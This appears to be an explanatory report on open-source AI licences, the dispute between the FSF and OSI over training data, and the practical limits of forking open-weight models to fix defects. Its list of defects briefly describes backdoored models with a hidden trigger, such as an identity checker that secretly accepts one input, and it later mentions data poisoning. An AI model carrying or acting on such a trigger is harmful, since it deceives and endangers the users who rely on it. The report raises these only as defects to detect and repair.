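# Free and open-source AI licences and the value of forking a model to fix its defects

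## What an AI model release contains and what forking it means

Free software, also known as open-source software, is software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. Its developers grant these rights in a licence, a legal text attached to the program. Users of a faulty program can therefore repair it themselves or pay someone else to, without waiting for the original developers. AI developers now release many models under the same licences or ones based on them. But such a model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that a computer derived from examples, and people disagree about how far users can repair a model as they would other software.

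### How a fork repairs ordinary software

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language. A compiler translates the source into a binary, the ones and zeroes that a processor executes. Suppose an accounting program rounds a tax figure down where the law requires rounding up. Someone with the source can find the faulty line, change it, recompile the program, test it on a few sums whose answers they know, and publish the result. The original developer may accept the change into the next official version. If the developer refuses or has disappeared, the repairer can maintain a *fork*, a separate, changed version that doesn't need the original developer's consent. Programmers call the original developer's side *upstream* and those who build on the release *downstream*.

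Richard Stallman, who began the free software movement in 1983, often tells of a repair he could not make. Around 1980 he was a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, to which Xerox had given a laser printer. It jammed often, with nobody nearby to notice. Williams and Stallman's *Free as in Freedom (2.0)* describes how he had handled the same problem on an older printer. He added code that checked the printer at intervals and sent a message to every user with a job waiting, so somebody soon came to clear the jam. For the new printer Xerox supplied only the binary, and working out how it operated could have taken longer than dealing with five years of jams. On a visit to Carnegie Mellon University, Stallman asked a researcher who had the source code for a copy. In *Free Software*, a speech at New York University, Stallman (2001) recalled the answer as "No, I promised not to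 give you a copy." The researcher, by this account, had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

The story depends on Stallman's memory. Robert Sproull, the person most likely to have received the request, told the biographer Sam Williams that he did not remember it. In the first edition of the biography, *Free as in Freedom*, Williams (2002) left open whether the conversation took place. Stallman later revised the book and removed that doubt from his version of the chapter.

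The laboratory's own habits had been different. When it needed a program to prepare code for one of its smaller computers, Stallman copied Harvard's program, altered the source to suit the laboratory's system and added some features. A programmer at the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek & Newman borrowed that version and added more. The two then maintained a common version, so each benefited from the other's work.

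### The four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

Stallman's movement wrote these habits into a definition. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- **Freedom 0:** to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- **Freedom 1:** to study how the program works and change it.
- **Freedom 2:** to redistribute copies.
- **Freedom 3:** to distribute copies of their modified versions.

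The numbering starts at zero because the project added the freedom to run the program last, around 1990, but considered it more basic than the others. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to source code, which the project defines as the preferred form of a program for making changes; deliberately scrambled code does not qualify. Freedom 1 also covers using the changed version, so a device that runs its maker's modifications but blocks the owner's denies the owner this freedom. The licence must be irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. It also cannot restrict changes to those that someone else considers improvements, since "whether a change constitutes an improvement is a subjective matter."

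In 1998 part of the free software movement began to campaign under the name "open source", talking less about liberty and more about reliable software. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions for a program's distribution terms, derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-made operating system. The source must come in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. The licence must allow modified versions, and it may not exclude any person, group or field of use. It may require a changed version to carry a different name, so that users know whose work they are running. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, calls these criteria a little looser than his own but accepts that "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs. The disagreement over values makes little difference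 to someone with a bug to fix, because either label nearly always means that they may fork the program.

### The parts of a model release

The files that developers publish when they release a language model vary a good deal. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete release. For someone repairing a model, they fall into six groups.

| Part | What it is |
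|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine what the model outputs |
| Code that runs the model | The program that loads the weights and performs the calculation, including the architecture, which fixes how the weights enter into it |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | The tokenizer cuts text into numbered fragments called tokens; the template lays out a conversation in the format used in training, with markers where each turn begins |
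| Training data | The text, images or other material from which the weights were learned |
| Training code | The programs and settings that prepared the data and produced the weights |
| Documentation | Technical reports, test results, and "cards" that summarise the model's intended uses and its data |

Few developers publish all six. White and colleagues found that most releases contained only the architecture and the final weights, and they name data as the part developers most often withhold. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence or what else the developer withholds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses this term for most of the leading models loosely called "open source". It also treats release as irreversible, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer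 of a defective open-weight model therefore cannot recall the faulty copies or take the weights away from people who want to repair them.

Some releases include much more. With *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published the 6 trillion tokens it first trained the model on, the larger pool it drew them from, and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five more models with their checkpoints and training code. The largest has 2.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

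### How training produces the weights

A language model takes a run of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. At the start of training the weights are random, and so the predictions are worthless. In *pretraining*, a program feeds in text from the training data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have made that token more probable. With θ standing for all the weights and xₜ for the token at position t, the program tries to lower the loss

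L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

by repeating the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Here ∇L(θ) lists how the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Real training programs use refinements of this rule, and they estimate the loss on one batch of text at a time.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, names the later stages. Mid-training continues training on more carefully selected material, and a further stage prepares the model for longer texts. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well on some test. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and changes them further.

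A false statement in the output therefore does not come from a single line that someone could correct. Training set each weight through many small adjustments for unrelated documents, and a single answer depends on a great many weights. Instella-MoE has 16 billion weights and uses 2.8 billion of them to produce each token. Anyone can open the file and look at the weights, but a value of 0.0132 means nothing by itself. Researchers can sometimes locate weights that matter for a particular fact, and some editing methods depend on this, but finding them requires running the model and taking measurements.

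Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, contrasts AI models with traditional software. A binary follows from its source code by a known procedure, so someone who reads the source can know what the binary does. A model's weights depend jointly on the data, the code, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, and the software and chips used, so even someone who has every published component may fail to reproduce them exactly. Someone who corrects the training data and retrains from scratch therefore gets a new model, which may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the correction.

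Stallman could do nothing useful with the printer's binary, but someone with a model's weights can change its behaviour through further training, even without the original data. Free-software and open-source advocates disagree about which form of a model counts as the "preferred" one for making changes.

### The five steps of a repair

Repairing a model takes the same five steps as repairing a program: finding the defect, changing the model, checking the change, running the changed version, and getting it to others who need it. Each step is harder to take for granted than it was with the tax program.

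People find a model's defects mainly by observing its behaviour, either in ordinary use or on large sets of test questions. How they change the model depends on where the fault lies. They may correct a text file, train the weights further on a small set of examples (*fine-tuning*), alter selected weights directly (*model editing*), or train again from the beginning. The lack of source code causes the most difficulty when they check the repair. A programmer can trace which functions use a changed line of code, but further training may disturb behaviour on subjects the repairer never considered, so the tests have to range well beyond the defect.

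Running the changed version takes suitable hardware. Many users rely on *quantisation*, which stores weights with fewer digits so that a model fits on a cheaper machine. A repair that passed its tests at full precision needs testing again after quantisation. Uploading a corrected version does not update the copies people already have or the online services that still run the old weights.

A *derivative model* is any model made from another model's weights, so anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has made one. In this report, a derivative model is a fork only if somebody maintains it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* uses "fork" more broadly, to mean studying and modifying an AI system without needing further permission. The narrower sense is more useful here because a user with a faulty model needs somebody to keep working on it after the first upload.

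### What counts as a defect

A *defect* is behaviour or content of a model that its user, or someone else it affects, has reason to want corrected. People may disagree about what qualifies. In *Explain why freedom matters here*, a discussion on Debian's code-hosting site, a contributor gives the example of comment-moderation software, from which a sex-positive community and a children's site will want very different decisions. A change that one group considers a repair may well be a defect to the other, and a right to fork lets each group make the changes it wants.

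The defects that matter in the debate over forking are of several types:

- **A broken template.** The file that lays out the conversation has an error, so the model receives text in a format it did not meet in training, and its answers get worse.
- **A false fact.** The model gives a wrong date, say, or attributes a crime to an innocent person.
- **Political censorship.** The model refuses or slants answers on subjects that a government wants suppressed.
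- **Bias.** The model's outputs treat groups of people differently without good reason. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows bias through the successive training stages of OLMo 2, a study that depended on public checkpoints.
- **An unsafe file format.** Some formats for storing weights can also hold program instructions, which run on the user's computer when the file is loaded.
- **A hidden trigger.** Somebody has trained the model to misbehave only on a particular input. The Debian contributor imagines a model that checks identities and always accepts one secret input; until someone happened to try it, nobody would know.
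- **Unlawful training material.** The data included pirated books, private records or illegal images, and the model may be able to reproduce some of it.

Defects in a template or file format lie outside the weights, and a competent user can often fix them in an afternoon, as with ordinary software. False facts, censorship, bias and triggers are usually in the weights. Unlawful material originates in the training data, and deleting it there does not change the weights of a model that has already been trained.

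### What a licence grants, and what it disclaims

Copyright law ordinarily lets only a work's owner copy or change it, and a licence gives others permission to do so on stated terms. A *permissive licence*, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use and change as long as users include the required notices. A *copyleft* licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires people who share changed versions to do so under the same terms. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had no licence. Whether copyright covers model weights at all is unsettled.

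The standard open licences also disclaim all warranties, as far as the law allows. The MIT licence supplies the work "as is", and the GPL adds that the user bears the cost of repair if the program proves defective. Instead of a promise of quality, the user gets the right to change the work. With ordinary software that is a fair exchange, because the developer also provides the source code, which gives a skilled person everything needed to fix the fault. A developer who publishes only weights under the MIT licence makes the same disclaimer but gives the user much less to fix the model with.

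People who have permission to modify a model may still lack the skill or money to do it. Hatta reports that Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative when it wrote its AI definition, has called copyleft a "permission slip" because users still needed the expertise to act on it. Maffulli thinks AI coding assistants now fill that gap for ordinary programs. For models, computing power is a further obstacle. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish the properties of a release from what people can do with it in practice. A licence may allow anyone to modify the weights while the cost of fine-tuning shuts most people out. The paper describes a hypothetical organisation that publishes the weights, code and data of a model for a minority dialect and allows every kind of change. The dialect's speakers may still be unable to adapt the model because they lack money or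 training, or because nobody has told them that they can.

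## Free software and open source views on training data

For ordinary programs, the free software and open source movements agree that users need the source code, in the form a programmer would choose for making changes. In October 2024 they took different positions on AI models. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) concluded that users need the training data, under the same four freedoms as the software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) decided that a detailed description is enough when the developer cannot share the data. Anyone who has the data can repair a model by correcting the examples and training it again, but someone with only a description first has to find data of their own.

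### The Free Software Foundation's case for free data

The FSF published its first conclusions on 22 October 2024. According to a summary in the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a monthly newsletter, a machine learning application is free if its software is free and if its training data, along with the scripts that process the data, respect all users according to the four freedoms. (The FSF avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it doubts that such systems understand anything.)

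Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, presented *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025) at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels. They described the criteria as work in progress and said they were not machine learning experts. They argued that free software lets people decide what their own computers do, and that because people now leave part of that work to models, they need whatever determines how a model behaves. Their slides list the training and testing data, the model's structure, and settings such as the learning rate.

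The speakers used bias as an example of why users need to be able to do more than train a finished model further. Suppose a company trains a model on its old hiring records and the model learns to rate women lower. Someone with only the weights can train it further on fairer examples, but cannot look through the records to see how the pattern got in, or train a model that never learned it. The speakers said that, as far as they knew, further training could not remove a bias that a model had already learned, so users must be able to start again from scratch. But a few minutes later they listed the same point among their open questions. The FSF's case doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because even if further training can remove a bias, a user without the data can judge the model only by its behaviour.

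The usual objection to requiring training data is that nobody could publish the data behind a large language model, because there is too much of it and other people own the rights. The speakers replied that language models are a poor basis for a general standard. Many other machine learning systems learn from manageable amounts of data, and small systems may well become more common. The speakers wanted a standard that would last another forty years, and they were content for some existing systems to fail it. They also insisted on only two categories, free and nonfree. They argued that if the FSF began calling some systems "almost free", developers would have less reason to look for ways of training without private data.

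The FSF allows that it may be right to use a nonfree system. According to its October statement, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, some developers may have valid moral reasons for withholding training data, such as patients' medical records. The FSF would still call the application nonfree, but using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software components must also be free, and the developer must distribute the application in a form that reasonably supports further training, retraining from scratch in a different way, or both. A hospital that found a fault in such a model could then try to fix it through such training.

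At FOSDEM, an audience member raised the harder case of a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. Nobody could publish the training data for such a system. The speakers said they were still considering whether it could be morally justifiable while nonfree.

The FSF set no deadline, although the speakers thought the criteria would not take years. It does not appear to have published final criteria since; the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) for December leads with other campaigns. But its demands have become more specific. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes a post opposing licences that restrict use, in which the FSF said users need the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports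 a 2026 copyright complaint in which the FSF asked Anthropic for much the same on behalf of every user of its models.

### A stricter ideal for programming assistants

Three days after the FSF's statement, the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free-software projects, published a stricter one. *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) covers only AI assistants that write code. The charity had convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, one such assistant. The committee's ideal was "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout" (FOSS is free and open-source software). The developer would identify all the training data and put it on the public internet under a free licence. The assistant would help users add the right licence notices when it repeated code from its training data. People would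 use the assistant only to write free software.

A licence that imposed that last rule would break freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The committee avoided this problem by calling its statement an aspiration, not a definition. Its members believed that the public could not reproduce any system then available. This did not discourage them, because nearly every free software proposal had seemed unrealistic until somebody carried it out.

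### Debian's proposal of 2025

Debian's developers had to decide whether models without training data could go in "main", the section of their archive that holds only software meeting the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Mo Zhou proposed excluding them. Eight other developers formally supported the proposal, and discussion opened on 21 April 2025. Under the text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model released without its original training data or training program fails the guidelines, whatever its licence. Zhou left open whether such models could go in "non-free", a separate section for software that Debian may distribute but does not consider free. Zhou also acknowledged that developers who release useful models under MIT or Apache 2.0 are being generous, given what training costs.

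When the free software movement began, individual programmers could write a program such as the text editor Emacs by themselves and then declare it free, but volunteers cannot easily train a large model. According to Debian's appendix, people may want to define free AI but lack the resources to make any that is more than educational. Nearly every useful model would stay out of main. Zhou did not expect this to trouble users much, because they already download models from elsewhere, and Debian would not have to copy packages of more than ten gigabytes to thousands of mirror servers.

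The Conservancy's committee had been more hopeful, writing that hardware was now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly. Both statements can be true, since the hardware exists but volunteers don't own it. The right to retrain would then be useful mainly to universities, companies and public bodies. Other users would depend on them to retrain models, much as people who can't program depend on those who can.

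Thorsten Glaser thought Zhou's text too lenient and drafted a *Counter-Proposal*. Under it, Debian would distribute a model, even in non-free, only if its developers had obtained and used all the training works legally and honoured the licence of every one. For a model to enter main, all those works would also have to be available for inspection under free licences, and the training software would have to be in main as well. Someone else training from the same sources would have to get the same model, though the two files could differ in some bits if experts found no difference in function. Glaser also regarded a model's output as derived from its training data, so code written with help from a model in non-free could not enter main either.

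Zhou's text left several matters unclear, including whether a model could pass if its training data wasn't under a free licence. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that data can be public without being under such a licence. Many developers train on copyrighted text and rely on the American doctrine of fair use, which doesn't let Debian redistribute the text. Ian Jackson, a Debian developer, assumed that the data itself must be in main. geofft thought this reading made Zhou's proposal stricter in practice than Glaser's, even though Glaser was the one openly hostile to AI.

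Debian never voted on any of this. Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May 2025. He had written in the mailing-list exchange *General Resolution* (2025) that his own text was mature but the possible alternatives were not, and that he did not want people who disagreed with him to have only a few weeks to prepare theirs. Russ Allbery, replying in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), agreed with the decision and observed that people often don't engage with a question until somebody formally proposes a vote. Hartman (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, withdrew a rival option that had too few supporters, to make an accidental vote less likely. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records an August 2026 vote on a different question, the use of language models in Debian.

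The discussion also revealed that Debian had been distributing older machine learning programs without always having their training data. "Maybe we've been ethical hypocrites all along", Allbery wrote in a message reprinted in LWN's *Distributions quote of the week* (2025). He sympathized with a rule requiring source code for everything, without exception, but wanted Debian to be fairly sure what it was agreeing to. In the thread *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), he was reluctant to excuse developers who had deliberately deleted their data. Another participant asked about developers who still have the data and want to share it, but cannot because its licensing is unclear. OSI had written its definition largely with those developers in mind.

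### The Open Source Initiative's definition

OSI's board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a drafting process with more than 100 participants from 27 countries. The definition begins with the four freedoms, which OSI adapted to AI systems. The freedom to modify, for instance, includes changing a system's output. The freedoms apply to a whole system and to its parts, so a developer cannot call weights "open source weights" without also publishing the code behind them and information about their training data.

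To exercise the freedoms, users need the system in the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative divides this form into three elements.

*Data information* is an account of the training data detailed enough for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared. The description must cover where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how people or programs labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, including any that costs money, and explain how to obtain it.

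*Code* means the complete source code used to train and run the system, released under OSI-approved licences. It includes the programs that filtered the data and trained the model, along with their settings.

*Parameters* are the weights and similar settings. OSI suggests developers might also include checkpoints and the final state of the optimiser, which is the running figures a training program uses to set the size of its next adjustments. Someone who has them can resume training where the developer stopped. A developer may put a copyleft condition on any of the three elements.

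In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes according to what the law allows.

| Class of data | What others may do with it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Copy, preserve, modify and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Inspect it for as long as it remains available | Full details of where to find it |
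| Obtainable | Get it from its owner, possibly for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nothing, because it contains personal information, for example | A description detailed enough to build a similar dataset |

These answers require developers to share any open data, but the definition itself requires only a description of the data and lists of what is available elsewhere. Suppose a developer has written a million training examples that it could lawfully publish but keeps on its own servers. Read literally, the definition seems to let it describe the examples without releasing them. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, publicly took the stricter view, writing that a developer must release all the data it can legally share.

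### Why OSI accepts a description

OSI's reasons are mostly legal. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a diagnostic model on their records, but not to let strangers download those records. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Maffulli and Jordan Maris, an OSI policy analyst, gave further examples. An exception in European copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted works but not to pass them on. What counts as free to use also varies by country. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*, even though Michelangelo died centuries ago. Any very large dataset will also contain some copyrighted material that nobody noticed, and OSI thinks a model should not lose its open source status when somebody finds it.

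The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, which defended a draft of the definition, applies these arguments to Pythia, a family of models whose developers had released everything. They trained Pythia on the Pile, a public dataset that went offline after an accusation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appeared to be legal in Japan and unclear in the European Union. The Initiative asks whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan if a model needed a lawfully downloadable dataset to be open source. It also asks whether Pythia would have stopped being open source on the day the Pile went offline, and what should have happened to the applications people had built on Pythia.

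In *federated learning*, a model trains on data that stays at separate sites, such as hospitals, and only the resulting adjustments to the model leave each site. Nobody assembles a dataset that they could publish, so a rule requiring developers to publish one would exclude such models even if the developers were willing.

OSI also feared that a strict rule would penalise developers who disclose their data, since disclosure invites lawsuits. It argued that the companies behind closed models have probably trained on some of the same doubtful material, but that this is much harder to prove without a published dataset. A strict rule would also limit open source AI to models trained only on open data, which OSI considered a tiny niche. Under OSI's own rule, users who prefer a model trained only on public data can remove the unshareable data and retrain.

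Some critics had suggested synthetic data (data that a program generates to stand in for the real thing), which OSI rejected as expensive and untested at scale. Others wanted every component to be open. OSI replied that the GNU project had also compromised, by letting GNU programs depend on a proprietary system's built-in libraries if that led to more free software. In the forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a critic called this a false analogy, arguing that someone can run Emacs on Apple's proprietary macOS and check what it does, but that a model's output is tied to its training data in a way that Emacs is not tied to Apple's libraries.

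The legal reasons are good reasons to let such models exist, but weaker reasons to give them the same name as models whose data everyone can use. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, accepted OSI's point about medical data but still proposed calling those models "open weights". In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) also accused industry of wanting both corporate secrecy and the open source label. Maffulli replied in the comments that companies such as Meta were fiercely opposing the definition. The FSF would call the hospital's model nonfree, though it might excuse its use, while OSI would call it open source if the developer supplied everything else. Part of the disagreement is therefore over a label, but the label matters because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI.

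### Training data compared with source code

Schneier considers training data the source code of a neural network because "it's how the model gets programmed". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, agrees and would simply apply that definition to the data. A contributor to OSI's forum, in *Training data access*, compared weights released without data to an executable released under an open source licence without its source code. The comparison is reasonable because compiling and training both automatically turn something people have chosen into a file of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Much of a developer's work also goes into collecting and selecting the data, as another contributor argued in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, and outsiders cannot help with that work if they cannot see the data.

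OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. It argues that people write the Linux kernel line by line, whereas nobody writes a model's behaviour into its training data, and that training is much less predictable than compiling. More importantly, it says, researchers who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. A reader commenting on LWN (2024) thought that for most people the weights were the preferred form for making changes anyway, because no one can meaningfully review all the data and retraining on the same data produces nothing new.

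The FSF and OSI are closer than their supporters suggest on whether every part of a model has source code. In its slides, the FSF concedes that the parts of a model that are not software have "no equivalent of 'source code'". In the forum thread on the FSF's announcement, a defender of OSI's definition welcomed this as agreement on the underlying issue. But the FSF concludes that, if nothing corresponds exactly to source code, users should have everything they need to control the model, including the data.

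The phrase "preferred form" comes from software, where the preference is rarely in doubt. Recompiling a program usually takes little time or money, so a programmer who has the source has no reason to edit the binary. Retraining a large model takes many expensive chips running for weeks, so even a developer who has all the training data will fine-tune the weights to make the model more polite. The same developer might well go back to the data if someone had planted false documents in it, or if a court ordered the removal of a person's records. The preferred form thus depends on the defect. Someone making a repair through retraining would change the data first, so the LWN reader's correct point that retraining on identical data achieves little does not apply.

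A better test comes from OSI's own answers, which describe the purpose of open source as giving everyone the same ability to fork as the original developers. By this measure, a developer who keeps the data for the next version and gives others only a description has kept an advantage. The developer has no such advantage in federated learning, where they never held the data, or when the dataset no longer exists, because nobody can go back to it. Unfortunately, this test would also reward developers who delete their data before release, which is what worried Allbery.

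Some of OSI's critics are unsure how closely training data compares to source code. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who had worked on software licensing for decades, objected to the definition in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He called publicly available, freely licensed training data the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but said he did not know whether it was the only way to respect users' rights. Turning data into a table of numbers seemed to him philosophically much more complicated than compiling a program, and he expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

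Kühn complained partly that OSI had not waited. OSI had few systems to examine, and it had seen no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Kühn thought this favoured the companies that had moved first, and he wanted OSI to reissue the text as recommendations. He announced that he would stand for its board on that platform alone.

### Whether a description is enough to rebuild a model

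The most direct objection to data information is that nobody can train a model on a description. Kühn similarly argued that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process by which the developer built the system. A commenter on Schneier's post compared the arrangement to old emulators, free programs that imitated a games console or computer but needed a copy of its proprietary built-in software, which users had to find for themselves. The commenter added that if the developer had gathered its data by dubious means, others would have trouble gathering the same data.

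OSI replies that it never promised that others could rebuild the identical model. The Open Source Definition does not require *reproducible builds*, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical binary, although having the source makes them possible. Data information similarly helps developers build an equivalent system without guaranteeing an identical one. In OSI's example, a developer licenses posts from the discussion site Reddit and cannot share them. Another developer could take Reddit posts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and follow the published code and instructions to build an equivalent system. A hospital could train on its own patients' records, arranged in the same structure as the original hospital's.

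How far this answers the objection depends on what "substantially equivalent" means, and the definition gives no measure of it. Glaser's proposal did, since experts would have to find no difference in function between the two models. Suppose two hospitals use the same code to train models to read chest scans, each on its own patients. The models may be equally accurate overall and still fail on different people. The second hospital has gained something valuable, a working model that it can maintain itself. But it has not repaired the first hospital's model, and it cannot find out whether a particular mistake in it came from a mislabelled scan.

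A description of the training data can reveal some defects. If the first hospital reports that few of its patients were over 80, the second can guess why the model does badly on older people and include more of them. OSI makes a similarly modest claim in its answers, that a detailed description lets users understand the biases and categories behind a system. Maffulli and Maris went further in 2025, saying that downstream developers also need information to check for data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. A description helps much less with this, because a developer who failed to notice the planted examples will not have described them.

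Training data can become unavailable under either organisation's rule. OSI's rule lets a developer point to public data on other people's websites, and OSI acknowledges that links break and pages disappear. The FSF's rule would get users a complete copy at the time of release, but a copyright dispute can later take a published dataset offline, as happened with the Pile.

### What developers had released by 2026

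While preparing the definition, OSI's volunteers tested it on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both. OSI described this as a learning exercise and doesn't certify individual systems.

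The prominent models of 2026 did worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe OSI asks for. Mozilla had been sympathetic to the requirement. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, praising the requirement for going further than many supposedly open source models did.

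A Swiss public consortium, mentioned in Mozilla's introduction, released the weights, data and training code of a model outside the sixteen, and Ai2 did the same with Olmo 3. But for the models that attract the most attention, the argument between the FSF and OSI has had little practical effect so far, because someone who wants to repair one of the sixteen has neither the data nor an adequate description of it. OSI accepted descriptions in place of the data partly to keep open source AI from being confined to a niche, but the leading developers have not supplied even those.

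The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from the British industry body OpenUK, says that the definition "did not gain support". It reports that people now speak of "open weight" models and "AI openness". OpenUK prefers to measure how open each component is, as the Model Openness Framework does. OSI disagrees with grading. Maffulli sees open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not, and the FSF thinks of freedom in the same way. Usage among researchers is mixed. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved "open source" for weights released with training data and code, which is closer to the FSF's demand than to OSI's. He also placed models on a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia releases a good amount of their data but not all.

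The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has kept to its position. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (15 September 2026), it joined the Open Forum for AI in supporting calls for the United States to develop more open models. The next day, in OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James argued that users of open-weight models can run them on their own machines and fine-tune them with their own data, but can't fully inspect why a model gives a certain answer. The weights offer some insight, but a full inspection also requires the code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. She cited research on how Olmo memorises and forgets new information, which depended on access to its data and checkpoints.

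The Open Source Initiative (OSI) still listed version 1.0 as its definition of Open Source AI on its website on 1 December 2026, when it posted *ATO 2026* (2026), which presents a talk on the state of open source AI by Gabriel Toscano, an OSI fellow. Many developers have adopted the easiest part of open source, which is the licence. OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence. An approved licence does not by itself make a model Open Source AI.

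## The case for open weights under permissive licences

Many developers and businesses don't much mind that the leading open-weight models fall short of OSI's definition. They think people change models by training the weights further, so anyone with the weights and a permissive licence has most of the freedom that matters in practice. Open-weight models are also popular. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing models, had open weights. In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Neither figure measures how many users change a model, but users of open models could do so without asking the developer.

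### What users can do with the weights

Suppose a housing charity uses a language model to sort tenants' letters, and the model keeps filing reports of damp under general complaints. If the charity has the weights, it can run the model on its own computer, so the letters stay in the building and the charity pays only for hardware and electricity. If it has no suitable machine, it can choose among companies that host the model. The Open Source Initiative accepts that this is an advantage over a closed model, which ties users to one provider's infrastructure and fees.

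The charity can also stay on one version. A downloaded model doesn't change by itself, so the staff can count the misfiled letters, alter the model and count again, knowing nobody else has altered it in between. The provider of a hosted model can replace it at any time, although some, including OpenAI, offer dated versions to customers who want stability.

To fix the fault, the charity collects a few hundred misfiled letters, labels them correctly and fine-tunes the model on them. It needs none of the original training data. If nobody on the staff knows how, the charity can hire a contractor, because the permissive licence covers contractors too. With a closed model, the developer decides whether customers may train their own versions.

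Finally, the charity can keep the repaired model as long as it has a machine that can run it. If the original developer goes bankrupt or releases a successor that sorts letters worse, the charity's copy will work as before. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, stresses this kind of independence in his introduction to Mozilla's report. In one of his examples, East African farmers use a model small enough to fit on a phone to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. Krikorian writes of the people behind such projects that "none of them could have rented this".

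The damp letters are a favourable case because the charity knows what is wrong, can write the right answers and can count the mistakes. It could not do this for a hidden trigger it had never noticed.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

Users of a closed model can lose it altogether. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew its 2024 model GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, though business and education customers would keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. The company explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had liked. That share could still be about 100,000 people,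 according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

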